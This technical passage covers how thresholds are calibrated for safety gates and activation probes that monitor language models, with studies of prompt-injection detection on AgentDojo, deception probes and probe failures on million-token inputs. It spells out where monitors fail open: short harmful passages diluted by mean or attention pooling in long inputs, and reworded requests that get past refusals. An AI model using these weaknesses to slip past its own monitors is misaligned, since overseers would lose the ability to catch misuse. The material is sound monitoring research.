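A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that keeps the average of an error measure below a target. For the FPR of a gate, it chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{c(t)+1}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

where $c(t)$ is the number of calibration cases that score above $t$. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen request as a false alarm, which is the worst case.

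This works for a gate because a new harmless request is equally likely to have any of the $m+1$ ranks when its score is pooled with the $m$ calibration scores, provided that the order of the cases carries no information and no scores tie. Its chance of scoring above the $r$-th highest calibration score is therefore $r/(m+1)$. Choosing $r$ so that this chance is at most $\alpha$ gives the rule above.

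For a target FPR of 1%, the conformal guarantee needs 99 harmless cases, because $1/(99+1)$ is exactly 0.01. The order-statistic bound needs 299 for the same target because it is a stronger guarantee. The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a single set can give a much higher rate. With 99 cases and the threshold at the highest score, the true FPR is above 1% in 37% of calibration sets and above about 3% in one out of 20.

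For 1,000 harmless cases and a target of 1%, conformal risk control sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which is essentially where the usual rule sets it. The usual rule therefore meets its target on average, but this guarantee doesn't make the threshold any less noisy. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that such a guarantee fixes only the mean of the beta distribution, not the tail, which determines how often a developer gets a bad calibration sample.

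*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points as a rough guideline. At a target error rate of 10%, this typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%, with about 100 points above the threshold. At a target of 1%, only about ten points lie above the threshold, so the same relative precision requires 10,000 calibration points.

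The average false-positive rate can be enough for a developer who resets thresholds often or runs many separately calibrated gates, since high and low rates tend to balance out. The order-statistic bound is more useful to a developer who sets one threshold and keeps it for months, because there are no other thresholds to offset a high rate.

The conformal method also applies to other errors, as long as they can't increase when the developer makes the system more conservative. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of tumor pixels that an image model missed, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target even though the average met it.

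Results with language models also show the benefit of setting thresholds directly for a target error rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested language models that screen emails for phishing. At a target of 1%, conformal thresholds kept the error rate within the target. Thresholds from non-conformal methods missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and the one for Claude exceeded it by 3.0 points. These results are for test data from the same distribution as the calibration data.

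### Both guarantees in a running monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that check an answer while a language model is still writing it. A second model scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score passes the threshold. One version sets its threshold with conformal risk control. Another uses a stricter threshold, intended to keep the FPR below the target in all but a chosen share of calibration samples.

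In the first experiment, the monitors looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solves 26%. Both versions of the monitor kept the FPR within their guarantees. The conformal version caught more wrong solutions, as expected from its lower alarm threshold. Both raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, earlier than a more elaborate monitor that trains a separate estimator for each step.

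Controlling the FPR did not ensure good detection. On FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless exchanges, Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful answers with a scoring model trained for that data. On conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, where they used the general safety classifier Llama Guard, detection stayed below 80%. Using the generating model's own token probabilities instead of a separate scoring model took less compute but worked much worse. On Mistral's solutions, at an FPR near 30%, detection was about 50% with token probabilities and more than 90% with the separate scoring model.

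The same methods can limit the FNR if the developer calibrates on harmful examples instead. Schirmer and colleagues did so for the mathematics problems and kept the FNR at its target, but low FNR targets led to high FPRs.

Most of their scores came from separate models, not activation probes, but choosing a threshold requires only the scores. The target rates are a bigger limitation, because in the comparison with token probabilities they ranged from 5% to 50%, far too high for a gate that refuses requests by itself.

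### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees require calibration cases that were not used to train the probe. A probe usually scores its training examples more confidently than new ones, so harmless training examples score too low, and a threshold set from them is also too low. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026) measured this effect in a classifier that confirms commands from brain signals. At a target of 5%, the classifier wrongly accepted 9.1% of negative cases when the calibration data had also been used for training, and 5.3% when it had not.

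The order-statistic bound also requires independent cases. If a thousand prompts come from 50 users and each user tends to ask similar questions, the prompts are correlated, and the true FPR varies more than the beta distribution implies. The developer could sample one prompt per user, or treat each user as one case.

Conformal risk control requires only that the calibration cases and the new request be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose all the calibration prompts come from one randomly chosen day, and the mix of requests differs from day to day. A new request from the same day is exchangeable with them, so the conformal average applies to it. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence isn't enough for the order-statistic bound, so a developer could not use that bound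 here to certify the FPR over all days, however many prompts came from the one day.

Neither guarantee holds if the population changes. Both derivations assume that new harmless requests come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the new requests tend to score higher, the realised rate can exceed the target by any amount. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested language models that extract information or answer questions and hold back uncertain outputs. When the models were calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, 14 of 16 tests missed the target. These were hard cases, because the models' error rate was already above the target before any outputs were held back, and they did not involve safety gates.

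The confidence level also applies to one threshold at a time. If a developer certifies separate thresholds for 20 kinds of request at 95% confidence each, about one of them may exceed its target FPR. If the calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 64%. A single threshold for all traffic avoids this, but it limits only the overall FPR, so the FPR for some kinds of request can still be above the target.

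### Certified thresholds on four benchmarks

In 2026, Gao applied the order-statistic bound to activation probes on four benchmarks, with FPR targets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence. Gao checked separately whether there were enough harmless cases to certify a threshold, whether the probe detected much at that threshold, and whether the FPR held on the test data. These checks correspond to three sources of error in a gate, which are too little data, overlapping scores, and distribution shift.

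Models Under Pressure is the high-stakes dataset from McKenzie and colleagues. In LASR, the probe predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. AgentDojo tests AI agents on tasks in which a tool returns text with hidden malicious instructions, and the probe predicts whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will carry them out. ST-WebAgentBench has an agent operate customer-management software in a browser, and the probe predicts whether the agent will fail. The "harmless" cases are those without the event the probe is meant to detect, such as requests that Llama did not refuse.

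| Benchmark | Harmless calibration cases | Threshold for a 5% target (upper bound on FPR) | Threshold for a 10% target (upper bound on FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | highest score (4.2%) | 3rd-highest (8.8%) |
| LASR | 372 | 12th-highest (4.8%) | 28th-highest (9.9%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2nd-highest (4.7%) | 5th-highest (8.9%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | none | none |

ST-WebAgentBench has only 23 harmless cases, but certifying a false positive rate (FPR) requires 59 for a 5% target and 29 for a 10% target. The lowest rate that 23 cases could certify is about 12%. Gao's procedure therefore sets an infinite threshold and raises no alarms. Gao records this result as an abstention rather than as an FPR of 0%, which would look like a success. The problem cannot be seen from the probe's AUROC on this benchmark, which was 0.874.

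The next table shows how the activation probes performed on the test data.

| Benchmark | AUROC | FPR, 5% target | Detection, 5% target | FPR, 10% target | Detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |

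On Models Under Pressure, the realised FPR was far below both targets. This is expected with a small calibration set, since a threshold set at the highest of 69 harmless scores gives an average FPR of 1.4%. More harmless cases would have allowed a lower threshold and probably better detection.

Gao measured how much certification reduces detection on LASR. At a 10% FPR target, the certified threshold detected 77.8% of refusals. An uncertified threshold detected 81.3%, but its FPR was 11.4%, above the target. At a 5% target, even the uncertified threshold detected only 74.8%. Gao concludes that limited calibration data explains part of the shortfall at 10%, while overlap between the scores is the main cause at 5%.

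Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training set. On the other 762, the probe had a detection rate of 70.7% with a false positive rate of 1.8%, and 76.6% with one of 6.4%, so the repeated requests don't account for the result.

Combining activations with a text-only monitor raised detection at the 5% target from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure, and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. Before looking at the operating points, Gao set a requirement of at least 80% detection at both targets, and no monitor met it. A gate that only escalates requests might still be useful with a lower detection rate.

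The probe that averages activations over tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo but detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% target. Part of this gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over cases with up to ten attempts each. Even so, choosing the AgentDojo probe with the higher AUROC would have meant choosing the one that detected fewer harmful cases at both targets.

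### AgentDojo: 18.7% against a target of 10%

The last-token probe on AgentDojo flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%, at a threshold certified to flag at most 10%. Gao had the agent try each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, so each case had up to ten chances to be flagged. The calibration data used the same definition, so the repeated attempts can't by themselves explain why the rate exceeded 10%.

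An unlucky calibration sample or an unlucky test sample might explain it. To check, Gao calculated how often chance alone would produce so many alarms. For a known FPR $q$, the number of alarms $K$ among $n$ harmless test cases follows a binomial distribution. The developer doesn't know $q$, but at the fifth-highest of 100 scores it follows Beta(5, 96) if nothing has changed. Averaging the binomial probabilities over this distribution gives a beta-binomial distribution, a step that *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) also uses to predict test results from a calibration set:

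$$P(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}\, \frac{B(k+r,\; n-k+m-r+1)}{B(r,\; m-r+1)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, $n = 75$, $m = 100$ and $r = 5$. The expected number of alarms is 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017. This probability already accounts for the chance that the finite sample gave an unlucky threshold. Even if the true FPR were 10%, the probability of 14 or more alarms would be about 1.6%.

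Gao takes this as evidence of a mismatch between the calibration and test data, though both came from the same benchmark and the agent, code and threshold stayed the same. The two sets contained different user tasks, but the result doesn't show what caused the mismatch.

Another possible explanation is that the cases are not independent. AgentDojo builds its security cases by pairing user tasks with malicious goals, so several cases can share a user task. If their scores tend to be correlated, the 100 calibration cases and 75 test cases contain less information than the same numbers of independent cases, and 14 alarms would be more likely than the formula implies. Gao also examined several monitors and targets without correcting for the number of comparisons. A probability of 0.0017 would remain small after a modest correction, but the independence assumption is harder to check. Whatever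 the explanation, the certificate did not hold for the cases on which the gate would have been used.

The AgentDojo test also had only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. Gao therefore labeled the test's support insufficient and did not add cases afterwards. The shortfall mainly affects the detection rates, since the FPR is calculated from the harmless cases.

### A lower AUROC with better detection

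In one exploratory run on LASR, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the FPR is between 0 and 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified threshold for a 10% target, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would therefore have selected the worse one for this target.

The improvement may not generalise, so the run doesn't establish a better way to train probes. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this method. A separate version for the 5% target, chosen before testing, lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

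Gao does not argue that activation monitors fail in general. The four benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks, and Gao had seen earlier results for two of them, Models Under Pressure and LASR, before the analysis. The other two tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the probe, or measure how much human review or blocked work false alarms cause. No gate met all of Gao's requirements on any of the four benchmarks, so the audit has no example of a certified threshold that worked as intended with sufficient detection.

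## Alarms per token, per request and per task

An FPR is ambiguous unless the developer states the alarm unit, which is what counts as one case, such as a token, a request, a conversation or a task. Suppose users hold 1,000 harmless conversations of ten requests each, and a gate flags 500 of the 10,000 requests. The FPR per request is 5%, but the share of conversations with at least one false alarm could be as low as 5%, if the alarms all fall in the same 50 conversations, or as high as 50%, if each falls in a different one.

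### How errors compound

Let $p$ be the probability that the gate flags one harmless request, and $n$ the number of requests in a conversation. If the alarms are independent, the gate lets all $n$ requests through with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the FPR per conversation is

$$R = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates the result for a rate of 5% per chance:

| Chances per case | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
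| FPR per case | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Without independence, $p$ and $n$ only give a range. A false alarm on the first request is already a false alarm on the conversation, so $R$ is at least $p$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so $R$ is at most $np$:

$$p \le R \le \min(1,\, np)$$

$R$ reaches its lower limit, $p$, if the gate always flags either every request in a conversation or none of them, and its upper limit, $np$, if it never flags two in the same conversation. In the example, these limits are 50 and 500 conversations, and independent alarms would affect about 401. Real alarms probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about exploits tends to ask more, and this would bring $R$ below the independent figure. The developer needs data on whole conversations to find where $R$ lies in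 this range, because more data on single requests can't settle it, as Gao points out.

A developer can divide the target false positive rate for a conversation by the number of requests in it. A rate of 0.5% per request keeps the rate for ten-request conversations at or below 5%, however the alarms cluster, but it may greatly reduce detection. Alternatively, the developer can calibrate on whole conversations, taking the highest score in each harmless conversation as one calibration score, as Gao does with up to ten attempts per AgentDojo case. With ten requests per conversation, 10,000 requests then provide only 1,000 calibration scores, so the threshold is noisier. The threshold also holds only for conversations of similar length, because the highest of 50 scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten.

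Misses also compound over repeated attempts. Suppose a gate catches 80% of attack attempts, independently of one another, and an attacker tries ten times. The probability that at least one attempt gets through is 89%. If the first alarm leads to a suspended account, the probability falls to 20%, because the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through. The detection rate per attempt is the same in both cases, so a developer can't work out from it alone how often attackers succeed.

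The shadow deployment of Cunningham and colleagues had a refusal rate of 0.05% per query. At that rate, a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were independent. If they weren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 0.05% to 50%. When measuring attacks, Cunningham and colleagues count an exchange as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point while the model is answering. Some harmful text may already have appeared by then, and they note that this may understate the share of successful attacks.

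### Combining the scores of many tokens

The same arithmetic applies within a request, because a probe scores every token. If token alarms were independent, an FPR of 1% on 1,000-token requests would require an FPR of about 0.001% per token. Neighboring tokens have similar contexts, so their alarms cluster and the requirement is less strict. It still depends on the length of the request, and the rule for combining token scores determines how.

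With token scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j$ and the maximum is simply the highest score. An exponential moving average updates a running value at each token:

$$e_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)\, e_{j-1}$$

The gate then uses the highest value of $e_j$. Attention weighting is a weighted mean in which the probe learns to set each token's weight from the activations. The maximum of rolling means is the highest average score over any window of, say, ten consecutive tokens.

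As an example, a text contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens that each score 4, and its other tokens all score −2. The gate flags the text if its combined score is above 0. The example assumes that attention weighting gives each harmful token about 148 times ($e^5$) the weight of a harmless one.

| Rule | 200 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
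| Attention weighting | 3.96 | −1.22 | −1.91 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging scores across tokens should miss short harmful passages in long inputs. Attention weighting should miss them too, but only when inputs are even longer, because even a large weight on each harmful token is too small once harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one.

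If a detector flags a text whenever its highest token score crosses a threshold, longer harmless texts are more likely to be flagged. Suppose each harmless token has a one in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The detector then flags 0.2% of harmless texts with 200 tokens, 63% of those with 100,000 tokens, and almost all of those with a million.

Smoothing prevents false alarms from isolated high scores if it is strong enough. If one harmless token scores 8 and its neighbors score −2, a ten-token rolling mean reaches only −1, as does a moving average with $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the moving average reaches 3 and the gate raises a false alarm. The FPR still rises with text length under any of these rules, because a longer text contains more windows. Anthropic proposed moving averages in 2025 specifically for long inputs, where dangerous content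 had too little effect on the mean. Cunningham and colleagues also use one in their current system, partly because it stores only one number between tokens.

Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, compared several rules for combining token scores into one score per answer, using answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. The maximum did best, and the mean of the top three scores and a rule based on a 20-token window came within 0.005 of its F1 score. The 90th percentile failed on long answers. This rule leaves out the top tenth of the scores, so a harmful passage that makes up less than a tenth of the text hardly affects it. The training texts had at most 1,024 tokens, so the good result for the maximum is little evidence of how it would perform on very long inputs.

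They also describe triggers that require several threshold crossings. Whether those crossings must be consecutive matters for long texts, because a cumulative count grows with length. If 1% of harmless tokens cross the threshold independently, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 97% chance of at least five crossings in total, but five in a row are extremely unlikely.

Smoothing doesn't help when the misleading scores are close together. *Segment-Level Coherence* examined this problem in individual exchanges.

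*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which probes raised false alarms when users discussed in-game strategy. The probes reacted mainly to keywords, and smoothing their scores with a moving average ($\alpha = 0.1$) did not prevent the false alarms.

Taking the maximum token score is also a poor choice when the label depends on the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues found that the plain mean, attention weighting and a related score-weighted average worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations. They found that the maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close only on a set of medical dialogues, and they suspect that specific words in those dialogues were enough to identify the label.

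### Gemini probes on million-token inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested how probes trained on short inputs perform on very long ones. They trained cyber-misuse probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 short examples. For the long harmless inputs, they took coding requests from user traffic and added related GitHub repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

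They trained each design 100 times with different random seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation loss.

Their threshold rule gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice the rule minimised $(50\,\text{FPR} + 5\,\text{FNR})/55$, and no long input influenced the threshold.

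| Design | FPR, short ordinary | FPR, long ordinary | FNR, short attacks | FNR, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
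| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

Both predictions held. The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, while its false positive rate on long inputs stayed low. The attention probe failed in the same way. In Kramár and colleagues' own figures, it raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed seven out of eight attacks, although they write that it overtriggers on these inputs.

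The MultiMax probe from Kramár and colleagues has several heads, each of which scores every token, and it adds up the highest score from each head. With 20 heads, it caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of long harmless inputs, against 1.12% of short ones. In a million harmless tokens, each head's highest score can come from a different, unrelated token, and the probe still adds these scores together. By the compounding formula, about 150 independent short prompts would produce the same increase. The corresponding number is about 14 for the moving average, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and less than 2 for rolling attention. Length may not be the only cause, since the long prompts also contained whole code repositories, which the short ones lacked.

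The 82% is an extreme case. A MultiMax probe with the default number of heads flagged 7.76% of long harmless inputs, and some MultiMax designs varied widely between training runs.

The moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 17% of single harmless security questions. The mean probe flagged only 8% of the harmless conversations, but it missed 63% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 5% for the moving-average probe. The percentages for harmless conversations appear to come from a test set of only 61, so they are rough.

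A single overall error rate can hide these failures. The attention probe missed most long attacks, but its weighted test error was 3.53%, slightly lower than the 3.71% of the small language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Designs that cope better with length

The rolling attention probe applies attention weighting within a window of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

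Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $a_j$ is its attention weight. Tokens outside the window can't dilute the score of a harmful passage, and a single high score counts only in proportion to its weight. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further experiments. On long inputs, it had a false positive rate of 1.23% and a false negative rate of 3.03%.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs, and the best one combined the highest and lowest values of learned features across the text. The probes trained only on short inputs, but the feedback used to guide the search included errors on some long ones. The best design's result on long inputs is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling attention probe's result.

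Training on long inputs also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% for the version trained on short inputs. Its weighted test error was 2.38%, against 2.53% for the AlphaEvolve probe, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations of the long prompts didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. At 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations of a million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes for a single layer.

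A developer could also set a separate threshold for long inputs, calibrated on long harmless prompts. This might help a detector that uses the maximum score, which catches long attacks but needs a higher threshold. It would do little for a detector that uses the mean, because the harmful passage in the 100,000-token example raises the mean by only 0.006, and ordinary differences between documents could easily be larger than that.

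The weights in the threshold rule also affect the comparison. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 after finding extremely high false negative rates. With the original weight, the mean probe missed all the long attacks and the attention probe missed 92%, so these failures don't depend on the change. The better designs were more sensitive to the weight. With the original value, the rolling attention probe would have missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, and the AlphaEvolve probe would have missed 30% instead of 5%.

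### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a language model decides only the requests that score between the probe's two thresholds. To choose those thresholds, they calculate the loss for each request if it is passed, flagged, or sent to the language model. They start by sending every request to the language model, then hand requests over to the probe from both ends of the score range, passing the lowest-scoring ones and flagging the highest-scoring ones. At each step they choose the end where the error rises least per language model call avoided. The error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

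For a budget between those of two such policies, the developer can choose between them at random for each request. The policy with the lowest error never requires a random choice. Kramár and colleagues warn that randomness may be undesirable in a misuse gate, because an attacker could send the same prompt repeatedly until it gets through.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade cost roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. The main figure shows 8% of requests going to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same operating point. The researchers drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the best point may look slightly better than it would on new data. They consider this unproblematic because they varied only one parameter.

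A few long prompts can use most of the compute even if they are a small share of requests, because one prompt of a million tokens contains as many tokens as 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. The larger model can also miss long attacks; Flash missed 6% of them, and Flash Lite missed 55%. The larger model can't catch an attack that the probe has already classified as safe, so a cascade built on the mean probe would need a very low lower threshold to catch long attacks.

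McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule. They sent the requests with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This improved results even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different errors. Half of the requests in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. In the million-request example, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, scores near the median would come from ordinary harmless requests, so the rule would send those to the language model.

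### How certain the ranking is

Most of the operating points on the cost curves have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent ranking of the methods. A probe's interval shows how much its test error might change with another 100 training runs, whereas a language model's interval shows how much its error might change with another test sample.

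A probe's interval therefore leaves out the noise from a limited test set, which can be considerable. The FNRs on long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, so the 3.03% for rolling attention would be seven missed attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 1% to 6%, and it would be wider if many attacks shared the same harmful request.

The rolling attention probe's advantage over the two linear probes is unlikely to be training noise, since the probe had a lower test error than both every time Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs. It had a lower error than the AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time, about what chance would give. A variant that uses the MultiMax rule after training had a slightly lower test error, 2.50% against 2.64%, but they didn't select it because its error bars were far larger.

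## What a change in the inputs does to each error rate

A developer can have plenty of calibration data and a good rule for combining token scores, and the error rates can still move once users send different requests. For a score $s$ and a fixed threshold $t$, the two rates are

$$\text{FPR} = P(s > t \mid \text{harmless}) \qquad\qquad \text{FNR} = P(s \le t \mid \text{harmful})$$

The FPR depends only on the scores of harmless requests, and the FNR only on the scores of harmful ones. If attackers find phrasings that get lower scores, the FNR rises and the FPR doesn't change. If a company opens its chatbot to programmers, whose harmless questions get higher scores, only the FPR rises. A developer therefore can't use a change in one rate to infer whether the other has changed, unless the same cause has moved both sets of scores.

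### Three kinds of shift

A covariate shift changes how common different requests are, while each request keeps its label. Suppose the staff of a security company start using a chatbot, so questions like the Equifax one become more common. These questions are as harmless as before, but they score higher than ordinary chat, so the FPR rises. The FNR can change in the same way when a different kind of attack becomes more common. A move to longer inputs, on which several of the Gemini probes failed, is also a covariate shift.

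A base-rate shift changes the share of requests that are harmful, but not the mix of requests within each class. The FPR and FNR stay the same, but precision and the number of alarms change.

A concept shift changes which requests count as harmful. Suppose a gate flags 10 of 1,000 harmless requests and 80 of 100 harmful ones. The company then forbids another topic, which makes 50 of the harmless requests harmful, including 5 that the gate had flagged. The FPR falls from 1% to 0.5% (5 of 950) and the FNR rises from 20% to 43% (65 of 150), even though every request's score stays the same.

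| Shift | What changes | FPR | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | the mix of requests | can change | can change | can change |
| Base-rate | the share of harmful requests | same | same | changes |
| Concept | which requests count as harmful | can change | can change | can change |

Changing the definition of a harmful request can have a large effect on a real detector's measured FNR. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a prompt filter for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests, reworded to get past the model's refusals. At a threshold with an FPR of 5.7% on ordinary data, the filter blocked 35 of them, an FNR of 65%. The model produced harmful text in response to 27 of the 100, and the filter blocked 4 of those 27. If a developer counts only the requests that succeed, the FNR is 85%. That figure is rough because it rests on 27 cases and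 relies on an automated judge to identify harmful text.

Real changes often combine the three kinds. A new group of users can ask about different topics and send a different share of attacks, and the developer may tighten the policy for them at the same time.

### A worked example

Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 25%. The table shows how these rates change if the score distributions change and the threshold doesn't.

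| Change in scores | FPR | FNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 25% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 12% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 43% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores spread out (standard deviation 1.3) | 3.7% | 25% | 0.966 |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 1.0% | 63% | 0.921 |

If all scores rise by 0.5, the gate fails closed, meaning that it flags many more harmless requests than intended. With a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would raise about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000 and catch 88 attacks instead of 75. If all scores fall by 0.5, the gate fails open, meaning that it becomes more permissive than the developer intended. The share of missed attacks rises from 25% to 43%, but users would notice little because false alarms become rarer.

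AUROC stays at 0.983 in both cases, so a developer who measured only AUROC on the new data would conclude the detector still worked as before.

The FPR can also rise without a change in the average score. When harmless scores spread out around a mean that stays at 0, more of them lie far from it, and the FPR rises even more than it does when all scores rise by 0.5.

Stricter targets are more fragile. The next table applies the same upward shift of 0.5 to gates with other thresholds.

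| Target FPR | Threshold | Realised FPR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

For a small shift $\delta$, the FPR grows by a proportion of roughly

$$\delta \cdot \frac{\varphi(t)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the share of harmless scores below $t$. The fraction compares the number of scores just below the threshold, which the shift is about to push over it, with the number already above. It is about 2.1 at a target of 5%, 2.7 at 1% and 3.4 at 0.1%. Moving the threshold further into the tail leaves few scores above it relative to those just below, so a small shift has a large relative effect.

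In percentage points, the FPR rises more at looser targets, by 7.6 points at a 5% target and 2.4 points at a 1% target. How the increase varies with the target also depends on the shape of the tail. If the tail were exponential, the same shift would multiply the FPR by the same factor at every target. Real scores may not follow either shape, and a small calibration set has few tail scores from which to judge the shape.

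### Why scores move

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, including features that have nothing to do with harm. If the harmful examples are mostly formal and the harmless ones mostly casual, the probe gives some weight to formality. Suppose that weight adds 1 to the score of a formal text. If users who used to write casually start to write formally, harmless scores rise by 1, while harmful scores don't change because the attacks were already formal. In the worked example, the FPR would rise from 1% to 9% and the FNR would not change.

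The probes of McKenzie and colleagues learned cues of this kind. A classifier based only on which words occurred got 88.9% of their training labels right. Words such as "crisis" indicated high stakes, and words such as "minor" indicated low stakes. The researchers removed the examples that relied most on such words, but the probe still reacted to single words. It flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question with "emergency" deleted. Humor sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes requests.

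The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic test data like the training data. On six datasets from other sources, the same probes averaged about 0.916, and the kind of error they made varied by dataset. In a set of social media posts about mental health, they raised many false alarms on very short remarks without context, such as "Seriously kidding". In ToolACE, where a model uses software tools, they missed many high-stakes cases because the stakes depended on the setting. For example, giving a stock price is routine in most conversations, but the stakes are high when a financial company trades on the answer.

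On most of these datasets, the probes' outputs were too low, so most cases with an output just under 0.5 were high-stakes. A developer who kept a threshold of 0.5 would not have flagged them.

For some deception probes, the wording of the training prompts matters most. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was trained on the same factual statements presented twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and learned to tell which instruction the model had received. The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

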